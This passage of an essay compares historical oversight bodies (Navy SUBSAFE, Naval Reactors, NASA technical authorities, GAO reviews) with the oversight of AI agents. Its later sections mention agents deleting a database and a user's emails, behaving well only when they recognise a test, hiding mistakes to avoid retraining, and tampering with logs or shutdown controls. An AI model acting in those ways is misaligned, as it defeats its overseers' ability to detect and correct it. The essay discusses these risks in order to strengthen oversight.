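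The Board took much of the idea from the US Navy. Two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding. The Navy also has Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors on its ships. In both, the people in charge of safety requirements are separate from the managers who handle budgets and schedules. A SUBSAFE manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from both the technical authority and the organisation that checks compliance.

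The Navy also made it easier to disagree. Naval Reactors encouraged minority opinions, and if nobody offered one, managers had to examine the proposal critically themselves. Its director served for at least eight years, which made the job more stable than most political appointments.

The Navy's safety authorities were both expert and independent. Naval Reactors designed and tested reactors and trained the people who ran them, so it could understand whatever a ship's officers or a contractor proposed. The Board wanted technical authorities to have a voice "equal to yet independent of" the programme managers. This supports the parity view in one respect, although the organisation as a whole matched the expertise of the people it oversaw, so no single inspector had to.

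By 2003 the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident, but this doesn't prove that its structure was responsible. The Board chose organisations with good records, so its comparison can't show how often similar structures had failed elsewhere. The Navy also had far more operating experience to learn from than the shuttle programme, whose spacecraft had together spent about three years in orbit.

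### What NASA adopted

Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, warned that cost and schedule pressure would return within 18 months. According to SpaceNews, he wanted a permanent process for raising concerns, so that safety would not depend on top managers stepping in.

NASA created a system of technical authorities after the Board's report. In 2017, GAO examined the division developing the Orion spacecraft and its rocket, and found that some people held both a technical authority role and a programme role. Holding both roles exposed them to cost and schedule pressure, which GAO compared to one of the causes of the Columbia accident. GAO recommended that NASA separate the roles.

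NASA partly agreed. It said the dual roles had worked, but planned to separate the engineering roles as the programme moved from development to testing, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Warns NASA to Avoid Management Mistakes*. GAO has since recorded its recommendation as implemented. Meanwhile, GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) found that the safety authority had conflicting responsibilities in a second programme, which pays companies to fly astronauts.

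That second programme includes Boeing's Starliner, which had serious problems on its crewed test flight in 2024. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a NASA investigation published in February 2026 blamed both faulty hardware and "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns". This does not establish that the technical authorities failed, or that the conflict GAO found in 2018 contributed. Still, the reviews of 2017 and 2018 suggest that an organisation can create an independent post and then gradually make it less independent through the duties it adds.

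### How AI agents differ from officials

The overseers in these cases were all watching other people. Some were junior or badly trained, but none faced a capability gap as large as the one that proponents of the parity view fear. The cases are therefore evidence about rank, power and independence, and only indirectly about ability. AI agents also differ from generals and governors in at least five other ways.

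| Difference | Effect on the need for parity |
|---|---|
| Agents act much faster | Strengthens it for the controls, but not necessarily for the person |
| A company can run many copies | Strengthens it during live supervision and weakens it during testing |
| Agents have no career to lose | Weakens the need for equal rank |
| Agents' motives are harder to read | Strengthens it somewhat, though access may help more than ability |
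| Agents run on computers that people control | Weakens it for as long as people keep control |

A Han inspector could report once a year and still be useful, because a corrupt administrator might stay in office for several years. Hentsch needed more than a day to reach the First Army. Neither method is fast enough to stop an AI agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. A tribune's veto would also usually come too late, since he had to be present to use it.

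Requiring approval in advance, as with the commissar's signature, works better for fast agents because nothing happens until the overseer approves it, although the wait slows fast agents the most. The controls must keep up with the agent, but the overseer doesn't have to, because a program can hold every deletion within milliseconds for her approval and let everything else through.

Copying an AI agent makes live supervision harder. The Red Army could pair commissars with commanders, but a company can't hire an engineer for each of 1,200 agents. Copies of one model may also share a flaw, whereas human officials are likely to have different ones. Before deployment, however, copying helps the overseer. She can put the same agent through thousands of tests, and a developer can correct a fault in every copy. Testing is less useful if the agent behaves well only when it recognises a test.

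The inspectors' reports worked partly through fear, since an administrator who read about a colleague's dismissal might take fewer bribes. An AI agent has no salary, family or reputation to protect. A report on its misconduct may help developers retrain it, but the threat of one won't reliably deter it. If the agent did learn to avoid retraining, it might do so by hiding its mistakes. Inspection after the event is therefore a weaker safeguard for agents than it was for officials, so overseers need more power to prevent harm.

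On the other hand, an AI agent can't have an engineer demoted, and she doesn't need a high rank for a stop button to work on it. She may need rank or protection against her own managers, though, and there the human cases apply almost unchanged. If the team building an AI model also controls the safety team's budget, the safety team is in much the same position as NASA's safety staff. An engineer with only oral permission to halt a launch is exposed as Hentsch was.

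Knowledge of human motives is less useful for overseeing AI systems. The Bolsheviks could guess at an officer's loyalties from his past, and the Han court's list of offences was based on familiar failings such as greed and favouritism. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails had probably lost the instruction to wait, and knowing about human vices would not have helped her predict that. Someone who understands AI systems well may anticipate more of these failures, but a right to repeat runs may be more useful than expertise for failures that leave no trace in the record.

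The best reason to think that a weaker overseer can manage AI agents is that the agents run on other people's computers. Liu Yan could cut his province off from the Han court because he controlled its taxes and troops. An agent, by contrast, depends on electricity, computing power and credentials that a company can withdraw without understanding what the agent is doing.

The overseer loses this advantage if the agent gains control of the logs and shutdown controls. Agents with administrator access, which OpenAI's agents obtained in July 2026, might be able to change the logs or interfere with the shutdown controls. A company that relies on a less capable overseer should therefore keep both on separate systems and give no agent the credentials to reach them.
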